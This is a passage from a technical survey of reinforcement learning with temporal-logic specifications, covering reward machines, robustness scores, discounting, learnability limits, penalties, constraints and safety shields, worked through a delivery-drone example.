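These experiments covered five simulated control tasks, from a cart-pole to a robotic hand. In each, the easier formula required one position to go above 3 and then below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. The harder formula also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The comparison agents received robustness as their reward and had either the last 5, 50 or 500 positions or a recurrent network as memory. After 400,000 training steps, agents trained with the reward machine satisfied the easier formula in every run and the harder one in all or nearly all. The comparison agents matched them on the easier formula in only one environment and did much worse on the harder one. Without the assumed measurement error, the reward-machine agents satisfied the formulas about as often, but usually by smaller margins.

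The results support combining a clock-based memory with an automaton-based reward, but they don't show how much each contributes. No comparison agent paired the machine's memory with a robustness reward, or a stacked history with the machine's reward. The reported robustness scores also count every negative value as zero, so they don't show how badly the failed runs went.

Memory remains the main limit. The list may need an entry for every deadline still running, and the experiments limited it to 50 entries. When the list is full, the machine discards new entries and the agent permanently loses the corresponding reward. If H3 allowed a minute and the drone took ten measurements a second, a continuous warning could create 600 entries. The hand-built monitor avoids this by tracking only the oldest unanswered warning. Bozkurt and colleagues suggest merging entries into time intervals, but have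 not yet done so.

### Using STL formulas as events

A designer can also keep an ordinary reward machine and use STL only to trigger its transitions. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* uses events such as "too close to the car in front for 10 steps in a row". With a similar event, the reward machine could penalise the drone for lingering near a wall.

Because the rest of the run is unknown, the method computes an interval that must contain the final robustness. After step 4 of the short flight, the robustness of H1 can't end above 0.05, the smallest margin so far. It can't end below −0.25 either, because distances are never negative. A transition can fire when the lower end of the interval is high enough or the upper end is low enough. If the upper end for H1 falls below zero, the violation is certain.

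In one experiment, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to region A and then to region B. It got 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. Some agents kept collecting 2 points per step and never went on to B. The researchers added a formula that ended the episode if the cart stayed on A's side of the track for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then reached a total of about 3,000 points, while some runs without the formula stayed near 800.

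The method also did well in a grid world where an agent had to fetch a key and open a door. On the largest grid, 12 × 12, the average reward was 0.98 with the machine and 0.20 without it, although on a 7 × 7 grid it was 0.97 either way. This is only weak evidence for STL, because an ordinary "has the key" label would have been enough for the first transition. The method works best with events that span a short time, because the machine's state does not record how far a long formula has progressed. With longer events, the reward may again depend on history that the agent can't see.

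### The minimum hides improvement

Even with enough memory, robustness can be a poor guide for learning. Suppose a policy scores −0.2 on H1 and −0.5 on H3. The robustness of both together is the lower of the two scores, −0.5. If training improves H1 to −0.05, the combined robustness stays the same, so the agent gets no credit for flying further from the wall. "Always" has the same effect over time, because only the worst step counts.

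In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) examined how well robustness measures help an agent learn and proposed a new class designed for that purpose. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) calls a measure "sound" if it is at least zero exactly when the signal satisfies the formula, and "shadow-lifting" if it increases with partial progress, a property the ordinary minimum lacks.

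A common repair is to smooth the minimum:

$$\min(x_1, \dots, x_n) \approx -\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta x_i}$$

With $\beta = 10$, the improvement in H1 now raises the score from −0.505 to −0.501, a very small reward for moving 15 cm further from a wall. With $\beta = 1$, the increase is 0.06, but the score is less accurate. Smoothing can also make the score indicate a violation when there is none. With $\beta = 10$, two requirements that are each satisfied by 0.05 get a combined score of −0.019. The error is at least on the cautious side, since a positive smoothed score always means that both requirements hold.

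*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) keeps the exact minimum and adds a separate reward for progress on each requirement. The extra reward is $\gamma\Psi_t - \Psi_{t-1}$, where $\Psi_t$ is the weighted sum of the individual robustness scores at step $t$, and $\Psi$ is set to zero at the end of the run. An improvement in H1 earns a reward immediately, even if H3 has a lower score. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards add up to $-\Psi_0$, which depends only on the starting state, so they do not change which policy is best.

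### The reward can vanish after a violation

Many methods reward the change in robustness from one step to the next, so that the agent gets feedback throughout the run. For an "always" formula, this feedback can stop when the agent needs it most, such as when the drone has come within 0.10 m of a wall and stays close for two more steps.

| Distance (m) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
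| Robustness of H1 so far | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Change in robustness | | −0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Current violation | 0 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.13 | 0 |

After the closest pass, the change is zero whether the drone moves away or stays at 0.12 m. Only a closer pass would reduce its reward. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner therefore add a penalty proportional to the current violation, shown in the last row. The drone now loses reward at every step it spends too close. Unlike the progress reward, this penalty can change which policy is best, because it adds the duration and depth of a violation to the objective.

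### Units decide which hazard counts

In the short flight, H1 had a margin of 0.05 m and H3 a margin of 0.5 m/s. Their minimum is 0.05, so the agent can raise its score only by flying further from obstacles. If the designer records distance in centimetres, the margin for H1 becomes 5 and the minimum becomes 0.5. The score for the same flight then rewards the agent for turning for base faster but not for avoiding the wall. H3 alone also mixes units, because it compares a percentage of charge with a speed.

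Designers usually fix this by dividing each margin by a reference value. Dividing by the limits, 0.25 m and 1 m/s, gives 0.2 for H1 and 0.5 for H3. A designer could also divide by the typical error of each sensor, so that the score shows how large an error would have to be to hide a violation. Bozkurt and colleagues rescale the position in each of their environments, and Jagabathula and colleagues let the user set a factor for each dimension.

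Multiplying a score by a positive factor never changes its sign, so these factors don't affect which flights satisfy the formula. But they determine how the agent weighs one hazard against another, and a designer can easily set this trade-off by accident through the choice of units.

### A higher average can mean more violations

Suppose policy A has a robustness of +1.0 in 80% of runs and −0.5 in the other 20%, while policy B always has a robustness of 0.1. A's average is 0.7, so an agent that maximises expected robustness chooses A, even though A violates the formula in 20% of runs and B never does. Bozkurt and colleagues reject expected robustness as an objective for this reason and use it only to evaluate policies.

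Krsmanović and Finkbeiner prove a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula, which in the simplest case is the expected robustness divided by the highest achievable robustness. If that maximum is 1.0, the bound is 70% for A and 10% for B. Both bounds are correct, since the true probabilities are 80% and 100%, but B has the lower bound even though it is more likely to satisfy the formula. The problem comes from randomness. They show that in a deterministic environment where a positive score is possible from almost every starting state, a policy with the highest expected return satisfies the formula almost surely.

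Capping the score reduces the incentive to gamble for large margins. With a cap of 0.1, A averages −0.02 and B still averages 0.1. But if the safest policy can reach a margin of at most 0.05, a cap of 0.1 might still favour a riskier one.

The assumed measurement error in Bozkurt and colleagues' machine also caps the score, because a probability can't exceed 1, but the effect depends on how large the assumed error is. In their worked example, a margin of 0.1 counts as satisfied with probability 0.6, a margin of 1.0 with probability 1, and a margin of −0.5 with probability 0. If each run were a single measurement, A would score 0.8 and B 0.6, so the agent would still prefer A. That preference is right if the sensor really is that inaccurate, because B would then often be in violation without the sensor detecting it, but wrong if the designer chose the error only to make learning smoother.

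Balakrishnan and colleagues remove margins from the objective. Their basic reward is a fixed amount given once, when the automaton accepts, so the expected return is that amount times the probability of satisfying the specification. B therefore scores higher than A. Two policies that are equally likely to satisfy the specification have the same expected return, even if one clears every wall by 1 cm and the other by a metre. Distances affect the reward only through potential-based shaping, an extra reward that speeds up learning without changing which policies are optimal. The automaton must have an accepting state that it never leaves, so a rule such as H1 needs an end point, for example "no obstacle within 0.25 m for 200 steps".

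## Does the highest reward mean the fewest violations?

The highest reward means the fewest violations if every run ends, later rewards count in full, and the agent earns reward only for satisfying the formula. Otherwise, the policy with the highest return may break the rules more often than another policy the agent could have learned. With discounting, for example, late violations lower the return less than early ones. For requirements that must hold forever, no learning method can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a fixed amount of training in an unknown environment.

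### When return equals satisfaction probability

Suppose every flight lasts $T$ steps. The agent gets nothing until the last step, when it gets 1 if the trace satisfies the formula $\varphi$ and 0 if not. Without discounting, the return $G$ is 1 for a flight that satisfies $\varphi$ and 0 for any other. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = 1 \cdot P_\pi(\varphi) + 0 \cdot (1 - P_\pi(\varphi)) = P_\pi(\varphi)$$

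The expected return equals the satisfaction probability, so the two rank all policies in the same order. If training finds a policy whose return is within 0.01 of the best, its satisfaction probability is also within 0.01 of the best. Expected robustness guarantees neither, which is why it could favour a drone that broke the rules in 20% of its runs.

A single penalty works equally well. If the agent loses 1 at the first violation and nothing afterwards, its expected return is $-P_\pi(\neg\varphi)$, or $P_\pi(\varphi) - 1$, so the best policy has the smallest share of flights with any violation. With a penalty at every step with *near*, the best policy instead has the smallest average number of such steps. Suppose policy A breaks H1 in 10% of flights for one step each, and policy B breaks it in 2% of flights for 20 steps each. A averages 0.1 steps per flight and B averages 0.4, so a penalty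 per step favours A, while a single penalty per flight favours B.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, extended the undiscounted approach to runs without a fixed length. Their algorithm is Q-learning without the discount factor. It fixes the value of the desired final states at 1 and of all other final states at 0, so each table entry estimates the chance of reaching a desired final state, which for the drone is "landed without a violation". They proved that the table converges to the true probabilities if the agent must eventually reach a final state, whatever it does.

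This condition matters because, without discounting, a value estimate can depend only on itself. If the drone can hover indefinitely, the value of hovering is the value of its best next action, which may be to hover again. The equation then reduces to $q = q$, which any number solves. A battery that drains at every step prevents this. In other environments, the designer can first merge each region where the agent could stay indefinitely into a single state.

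### What discounting does to a penalty

With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty at step 500 is multiplied by $0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066$, so a penalty of 100 for a violation counts as 0.66. A 1% risk of the same violation now has an expected penalty of 1. A drone that has to choose between the two gets more reward by accepting a guaranteed violation at step 500. It also gets more reward by postponing any violation it cannot avoid, since moving one from step 100 to step 500 reduces the discounted penalty from 37 to 0.66.

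Discounting also distorts rewards for success. Suppose the drone gets a reward of 1 for a delivery without a violation, and the flight ends at delivery. An alley takes 10 steps but leads to a violation 10% of the time, while a detour takes 30 steps and is always safe. The alley's expected return is $0.9 \times 0.99^{10} = 0.81$ and the detour's is $0.99^{30} = 0.74$, so the drone takes the alley.

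A discount factor above about 0.995 would reverse this choice, but a detour 200 steps longer than the alley would need one above 0.9994. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no discounted reward is right for every set of transition probabilities. Their argument fits a drone that can either attempt a delivery now or wait for the wind to drop:

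1. Suppose the wind never drops and an immediate attempt always works. Waiting never delivers anything, so a correct reward must favour the attempt by some margin.
2. Now give the wind a tiny chance of dropping at each step, and give the immediate attempt a small chance of failing. Waiting now delivers with probability 1, so it is the better policy.
3. The delivery after waiting comes so late that discounting removes almost all of its effect on the return. The reward still favours the immediate attempt.

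The designer has to choose the reward without knowing which case applies. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so adding memory to a reward machine doesn't help. Alur and colleagues note that a small change adapts the proof to safety properties.

Discounting is harmless in two special cases. In the first, every flight has the same length and the only reward comes at the last step, so discounting multiplies every return by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. In the second, the environment has no chance events, so a policy either satisfies the formula or doesn't, and a late success still earns more than a failure. Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics for this reason, but the assumption fails if random gusts of wind can affect the flight.

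Pushing the discount factor closer to 1 also makes learning slower and often unstable, and how close it needs to be depends on the unknown environment, as Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*.

### Rewards for traces that never end

A monitor never reaches a verdict on the loose version of H3, so there is no single moment at which to give the reward. A Büchi automaton handles such formulas by accepting an infinite trace if the trace visits an accepting state infinitely often. For the loose H3, it needs two states, "no open warning", which is accepting, and "open warning". Some formulas, such as "from some point on, never *near*", require the automaton to guess when that point has come. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton makes all its guesses early and is deterministic afterwards. The agent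 makes these guesses through extra actions.

The obvious reward, a fixed amount for each visit to an accepting state, can favour the wrong policy under ordinary discounting. Suppose policy A answers every warning at once for 100 steps and then ignores one for ever. Policy B has a warning open nine steps out of ten but eventually answers every warning. With a reward of 1 per visit and a discount factor of 0.99, A's return is 63 and B's is about 10, although only B satisfies the formula.

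Hahn, Perez and others proposed a remedy in 2019, which Alur and colleagues describe in their 2021 paper. After each visit to an accepting state, the run stops with probability $1 - \lambda$, and stopping counts as a success. The agent maximises its probability of success. A policy that keeps visiting accepting states for ever succeeds with probability 1, and one that makes only $k$ visits succeeds with probability $1 - \lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.99$, policy B now scores 1 and policy A scores 0.63.

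The ranking is correct only if $\lambda$ is close enough to 1, and how close depends on the transition probabilities. For H1, the accepting state is "watching". Suppose one policy has a probability $p$ of coming too close to a wall at each step. It will violate H1 sooner or later, so its satisfaction probability is 0, but its score is

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda+\lambda p}$$

With $p = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.99$, this is 0.99. A second policy that takes a 5% risk at the start and is always safe afterwards scores about 0.95, so the agent chooses the policy that is certain to fail. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.99999 lowers the first score to 0.09, and the agent chooses the second policy. But if $p$ is really one in ten million, the first score is again 0.99.

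In 2020, Bozkurt, Wang, Zavlanos and Pajic proposed a different method that uses two discount factors. In an accepting state, the agent gets a reward of $1 - \gamma_1$ and the discount factor is $\gamma_1$. Elsewhere it gets no reward and the discount factor is $\gamma_2$, which is closer to 1, so a long wait between visits to accepting states reduces the return only slightly. A run that stays in accepting states forever has a return of exactly 1. This method, too, is correct for discount factors close enough to 1, but nobody can calculate how close without knowing the transition probabilities.

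### Why training cannot settle "never, for ever"

The usual standard for a learning guarantee is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user picks a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure rate $\delta$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the method must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the environment's size, but not on the environment's transition probabilities.

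Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trace satisfies it. H1, H2 and both versions of H3 do not meet this condition on infinite traces, because a trace can obey each of them for any number of steps and then violate it. This includes the strict H3 because, although its deadline sets a time limit for each response, the requirement applies to every future warning.

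Their proof uses a pair of environments that a learner cannot tell apart in time. For example, a hovering drone might have two stabiliser settings. At each step, one setting has a small probability $p$ of carrying the drone into a dock, where it is safe for good, and the other has the same probability of pushing it against a wall. Otherwise the drone stays where it is. The first setting is the safe one in environment 1, and the second is the safe one in environment 2.

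In either environment, the drone can satisfy "never *near*, for ever" with probability 1 by always using the safe setting. But any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can do better than 0.5 in both. Until the drone has left its hovering position at least once, its data look the same in both environments and it can only guess. The probability that $N$ samples reveal nothing is at least $(1-p)^N$, and a guess is wrong at least half the time in one of the environments. The guarantee therefore requires $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \leq \delta$, or

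$$N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For a failure rate of 10%, this is 1,609 samples if $p$ is 0.001 and about 1.6 million if $p$ is one in a million. No fixed $N$ is enough for every $p$.

When $p$ is very small, the harm done by the wrong setting depends on the length of the run. Over 200 steps with $p$ at one in a million, the risk of a violation is 0.02%, so a wrong guess does almost no harm and the learner stays within its tolerance. Over an infinite run, any $p$ above zero makes a violation certain, so a wrong guess incurs the full loss, and the learner cannot detect the danger in reasonable time.

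Better exploration would not solve the problem, because the proof also covers methods that can sample any state and action on request. To extend the result to other infinite-horizon formulas, Yang and colleagues find a loop of labels that can repeat any number of times without settling whether the formula is satisfied, and build the same pair of environments around it. They also ran several published algorithms with values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples needed for a reliable result rose steeply as $p$ fell.

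Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety properties have no PAC algorithm, and traced this to a lack of robustness. In their example, two transitions are certain in the real environment. If a model gives each a probability of $1 - \delta$ instead, for any $\delta$ above zero, every policy that is optimal in the model satisfies the property with probability 0 in the real environment. Discounted rewards are robust because a small enough error in the model causes only a small loss. A designer who trains in a simulator relies on such a model.

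These are worst-case results. A learner may well find the best policy for a particular drone in a particular city, but it can't certify this from a number of samples fixed in advance.

### What each way round gives up

A designer can get a guarantee by changing the requirement, by assuming more about the environment, or by accepting one that holds only in the limit. Changing the requirement changes how a run scores. The table compares two changed requirements with an average reward that keeps the original meaning of H1.

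| First violation of H1 | 200-step horizon | Discounted LTL, $\lambda = 0.99$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Step 100 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Step 500 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 1 |

**Bounded horizons.** If every flight ends within 200 steps, all three of the drone's entries can be checked within a fixed number of steps, and PAC learning is possible. This suits a drone, whose battery already limits its flights. However, a drone flying at full speed towards a wall at step 200 still satisfies H1, so the horizon should extend to a safe landing. The guarantee also applies to one flight at a time. At a risk of 0.02% per flight, a fleet would average two violations per 10,000 flights.

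*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) gives a PAC algorithm for a version of linear temporal logic in which "always" scores $1 - \lambda^n$ if the first violation comes at step $n$, and "eventually" scores $\lambda^n$ if the event first happens at step $n$. If all operators share one discount factor, a finite reward machine can reproduce these scores exactly, but with several discount factors the best policy may need infinite memory.

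The drawback is that postponing a violation again counts as partial success. "And" takes the lower of two scores, so "deliver eventually and never come *near*" can favour a violation. With $\lambda = 0.99$, a drone that delivers safely at step 200 scores 0.13, while one that passes too close to a wall at step 80 and delivers at step 100 scores 0.37.

PAC algorithms exist for the original formulas if the designer can supply a lower bound on every non-zero transition probability. That bound can be no higher than the probability of the rarest gust that could push the drone into a wall, which training data are least likely to reveal. If the designer sets the bound at one in a thousand and the gust is a one-in-a-million event, the guarantee no longer applies.

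*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) replaces the known limit with a series of guesses. At stage $k$, the algorithm assumes that no transition is rarer than $1/2^k$ and uses the same number as its tolerance and failure rate. From stage 20 onwards, the assumption covers a one-in-a-million gust. The tolerance eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, so any policy within the tolerance of the best must be optimal. Because the failure rates have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and the algorithm produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. But that stage depends on the unknown environment, so the user never knows whether training has reached it.

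Chang and Bansal's algorithm has a similar guarantee in the limit, but it needs less memory because it doesn't build a model of the environment. One version reached the optimal value on every problem in a standard benchmark set, with far fewer samples than the earlier model-based method. Those results could be checked because the benchmarks have known answers, which a new drone task usually lacks.

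**Average rewards.** A reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on. The long-run average is 1 if no violation occurs and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of satisfying the specification. Alur and colleagues used this construction for safety, and the reverse (0 until the goal is reached and 1 afterwards) for reaching a goal. They left open whether average rewards could capture all of LTL.

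*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) shows that a correct translation always exists if the reward machine can read the environment's states and actions as well as the labels. The translation needs the machine's memory. If a car should visit a petrol station exactly once, for example, a memoryless reward gives the same long-run average whether the car visits once or never, because a single step doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps. The paper also shows how to learn the best policy by solving a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1, but the guarantee again holds only in the limit.

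Average rewards also become harder to use if the agent must learn in one continuous run without resets. Kazemi and colleagues' method for this setting works only for requirements that stay satisfied whatever finite trace comes before them. "Head for base again and again" qualifies, but H1 does not, because a single close pass at the start violates it permanently. They note that putting "eventually" in front of any formula makes it qualify. This turns H1 into $FG\,\neg\mathit{near}$, which allows any finite number of close passes before the drone starts to keep its distance.

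## When is a penalty too weak for "never"?

A finite penalty sets a price on a violation, and the agent pays that price whenever it expects to gain more than it loses. Suppose a shortcut past a wall raises the drone's return by 0.05, and a violation of H1 costs 10. If the shortcut adds $\Delta p$ to the chance of a violation, the drone does better by taking it whenever

$$0.05 > 10\,\Delta p$$

The agent therefore accepts any added chance of a violation below 0.5%, or fewer than 50 extra violations in 10,000 flights. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the limit to 0.005%, which is still not "never". Discounting also weakens the penalty for late violations.

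### How large is large enough?

In a finite environment there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the smallest difference in risk between two of them is above zero and some finite penalty outweighs every shortcut. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculated how large it has to be when a violation ends the run and there is no discounting. Any penalty above

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

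makes the optimal policy as safe as possible. $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step, and $D$ is the longest expected run under any policy that eventually ends. $C$ is the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of ending safely. The ordinary returns of two policies differ by at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$, and the less safe one pays the penalty at least $C$ more often. (Taken literally, their definition makes $C$ zero if two policies are equally safe, so only policies that differ in safety should count.)

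Let the drone's ordinary rewards range from −0.1 to 1 and its longest expected flight last 200 steps. In still air, where every policy either always or never violates H1, $C$ is 1 and a penalty just above 220 is enough. If gusts leave the safest policy only 0.1 percentage points less likely to violate H1 than the next safest, the bound rises to 220,000. The formula $G\,\neg\mathit{near}$ defines a violation of H1 in both cases, but the penalty needed depends on the other rewards, the length of the flight and the weather.

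Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. This can't be true in general, because no penalty is needed when the safe route is also the quickest. The bound is sufficient but may be far too high, and high penalties slow learning. In their grid world with a lava square, small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones took longer to train. Since $C$ is unknown before training, their algorithm sets the penalty from the range of the agent's own value estimates. In a simulated robot task, an agent trained with this algorithm had far fewer collisions than an ordinary learner and two constrained ones, but earned lower returns.

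Without chance events, a modest penalty can be enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) proves this for a penalty that the agent receives at every step after a violation, forever. A penalty of 0.35 per step is enough for the drone's rewards above if the discount factor is 0.99 and the violation comes at most 20 steps after the fatal action. In such an environment, an action either leads to a violation or doesn't, so the agent can't accept a small risk of violation in exchange for more reward.

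### When a high price stops the work

Raising the penalty can also make the task not worth doing. Suppose the drone has three options, and a delivery is worth 1.

| Policy | Return before penalties | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 0 |
| Deliver by the detour | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| Deliver by the shortcut | 1.05 | 0.51% |

The detour beats the shortcut only if the penalty exceeds 0.05 / 0.0001, or 500, and beats staying on the charger only if the penalty is below 1 / 0.005, or 200, so no penalty makes the detour the best choice. The drone takes the shortcut at penalties up to about 206 and stays on the charger above that. Staying on the charger is the right answer if "never" is meant literally, but a designer who wants deliveries with as little risk as possible can't get them by adjusting the penalty.

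Agents may stop pursuing their goals even when the reward favours pursuing them. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a small grid world, one for each of 50 arbitrary rules. Each run had two goals worth 10 points apiece, and each step subtracted 0.1. The penalties were 20 for breaking the rule and 5 for a collision. In a familiar layout, agents with the simpler of two network designs reached 100% of their goals without these two penalties and 10.7% with them. With the penalties, the share of runs that reached both goals without breaking the rule rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%. The penalised agents waited on 55.4% of steps, which Li and colleagues offer as a possible explanation.

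Under that reward, an agent that reaches both goals in 30 steps and breaks the rule once scores −3, while one that waits through a 200-step training episode scores −20, so waiting was not the best policy. The agents probably broke the rule several times in early attempts, then moved too little to find a better policy. The experiment removed both penalties together and trained each network once per rule, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for breaking the rule.

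### A limit instead of a price

A constrained Markov decision process has a cost signal separate from the reward. The agent maximises its return while keeping its expected cost within a limit. A safety team can defend a limit such as "one violation in 100,000 flights" more easily than a penalty of 220,000.

*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) computes the cost with an automaton that reads labels, as a monitor does, and assigns a cost when it enters a violating state. The agent also observes the automaton's state. The learner needs no model of the environment. It can use a Lagrangian method, which subtracts the cost times a multiplier from the reward, raising the multiplier while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it otherwise.

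Quint and colleagues tested this in 12 tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulations in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Two groups of agents used the Lagrangian method, but only one group saw the automaton's state. By the end of training, that group had fewer violations in nine of the 12 tasks. In one box-pushing task, its violations were 3% of an unconstrained agent's, against 39% for the other group, though its return was also lower (74% against 88%). Quint and colleagues report that the agents that saw the automaton's state did at least as well on both cost and return in six tasks. Their table shows six tasks when cost is accumulated during training, but four when it is measured by violations at the end of training.

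The limit in these tests was an average cost of 25 per run, which is far from "never". A limit of zero can be met only if some policy never violates the rule, and even then a learner may fail to meet it. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the limit to zero for both their constrained baselines, which still collided often.

A limit on an average also lets an agent offset risky behavior by sometimes doing nothing. With a limit of 0.5%, the drone in the table above could fly the detour every time for a return of 1. But if it takes the shortcut 98% of the time and stays on the charger otherwise, it averages 1.03 and still meets the limit. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the limit only to the flights that take place.

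### Ranked objectives

A designer can rank the objectives instead of setting penalties or limits. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms that maximise a first reward, then a second among the policies that are best on the first, and so on. It proves that the algorithms converge to policies that are optimal in this sense. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives such rankings from axioms about preferences and states that the smallest gain in the first objective outweighs any gain in the second.

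The order of the objectives therefore determines what the drone does. If "no violations" comes first, it stays on the charger. If "deliver" comes first, "no violations" second and speed third, it flies the detour, which no penalty could achieve. But under that order, the drone would also accept a near-certain violation to make one more delivery per million attempts.

Thresholds make the ranking less strict. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an agent by Neufeld that learns one table of expected rewards and another of expected violations, and compares actions using both, with a threshold. This needs no model of the environment, but if the threshold applies to a whole run, the right action depends on the history again, so a table indexed by the current state is not enough. For example, suppose the drone may take a total risk of 1% per flight and reaches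 an alley with a risk of 0.8%. It may enter if it has taken no risk so far, but not if it has already taken 0.5%.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024) make a related criticism in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. They say that the Bellman equation, the step-by-step rule behind Q-learning, doesn't apply to the existing methods, that these methods lack guarantees, and that some fail to reach the goal. Their claim about guarantees is too broad, given the proofs by Skalse and colleagues, but the failures to reach the goal are a practical warning.

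### Restraining bolts

The agent and the safety rule may come from different people. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a device, named after one in *Star Wars*, that an authority attaches to somebody else's learning agent. The bolt has its own sensors and finite-trace formulas. It gives the agent extra reward for satisfying the formulas and reports the state of each formula's automaton to the agent, but the agent never sees the bolt's sensor readings.

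The restraining bolt adds rewards but doesn't block any actions. The agent maximises the sum of its own rewards and the bolt's, so it conforms to the formulas only "as much as possible". The bolt needs no model of the environment, but its designer must know the rough size of the agent's own rewards to scale the extra ones. De Giacomo and colleagues leave the choice of scale outside their paper, so the designer must still work out how large the penalty should be.

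In their tests, two agents learned Breakout with the same bolt, which required them to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The agent that could shoot trained for five minutes, and the one that could only move its paddle trained for an hour on a slightly smaller wall. These results show that the approach can work, but not how reliably, because the researchers chose time limits long enough for training to always find a policy that met the requirement.

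Their proof that the agent can learn an optimal policy also requires that, once the agent knows its own state, the automaton's state and its action, the bolt's current readings add nothing to the prediction of the next step. This plausibly holds for H2 if the bolt has the camera, because the automaton moves from "waiting" to "satisfied" as soon as the zone is clear. It fails for H1 if only the bolt has a distance sensor, because the automaton's state changes only after the drone has come too close, so the drone gets no warning.

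### Blocking the action

A shield is a program that stops the agent from taking actions that could make a violation unavoidable. Waiting for the last step before a bad prefix would often be too late. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, therefore compute the shield in advance, as a game against the environment:

1. Combine the monitor with a coarse model that lists every outcome each action could have.
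2. Mark every combination in which the monitor is in "violated" as losing.
3. Mark another combination as losing if each of its actions has at least one possible outcome that is losing. Repeat until nothing changes.
4. During the run, block any action that could lead to a losing combination.

The shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden choice with a safe one. In one example, the valve on a 100-litre water tank must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Up to 2 litres flow in per second, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

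Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shielded agent never violates the formula if the model covers everything the environment can do, and that the shield blocks only the actions it must, given that model. In their driving simulation, an unshielded car still crashed at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In a grid world, an unshielded agent with a large penalty never reached the highest reward, but a shielded one did. Computing the shields for both tasks took about two seconds.

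The guarantee can fail if the model is wrong. Suppose the drone flies at 3 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s² in the model. It needs 1.5 m to stop, so a shield for H1 makes it brake 1.75 m from a wall. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 2 m/s², the drone hits the wall at 1.4 m/s, even though the shield acted as designed. A designer can add the tailwind to the model, but if the model allows strong enough gusts everywhere, there is no winning position and no shield exists.

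Probabilistic shields relax the worst-case requirement. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the lowest achievable chance of eventually entering lava on a slippery grid, and compares shields with different thresholds. Its tool generates the model from the simulated environment with one function call, which removes much of the manual work. For a real street, someone still has to verify that the simulator accounts for the wind.

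### Violations during training

The agent learns from a penalty only by experiencing violations, in reality or in simulation. If each flight through an alley has a 0.1% risk of a violation, the drone needs about 1,000 flights to see one, and about 10,000 to estimate the risk to within roughly a third. Constraints and restraining bolts have the same drawback. In the tests by Quint and colleagues, showing the agent the automaton's state reduced the cost accumulated during training in 11 of 12 tasks, but never to zero.

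A shield can prevent violations from the first step, but an agent that never experiences them may not learn to avoid them. Quint and colleagues also tested a simple block that looks one step ahead in the automaton and switches to the agent's next-best action when its first choice would break the rule. One rule for three Atari games forbade moving in the same direction four times in a row. The table gives violations per 100 steps after training.

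| Game | No constraint | Block during training only | Block during and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 13.59 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 9.74 | 8.30 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 10.88 | 14.62 | 0 |

In Breakout, the agent almost always followed the rule after the block was removed. In Space Invaders, it broke the rule more often than an agent trained without one. A designer who trains with a shield and then removes it, perhaps to save computing power on the drone, may therefore lose all the benefit.

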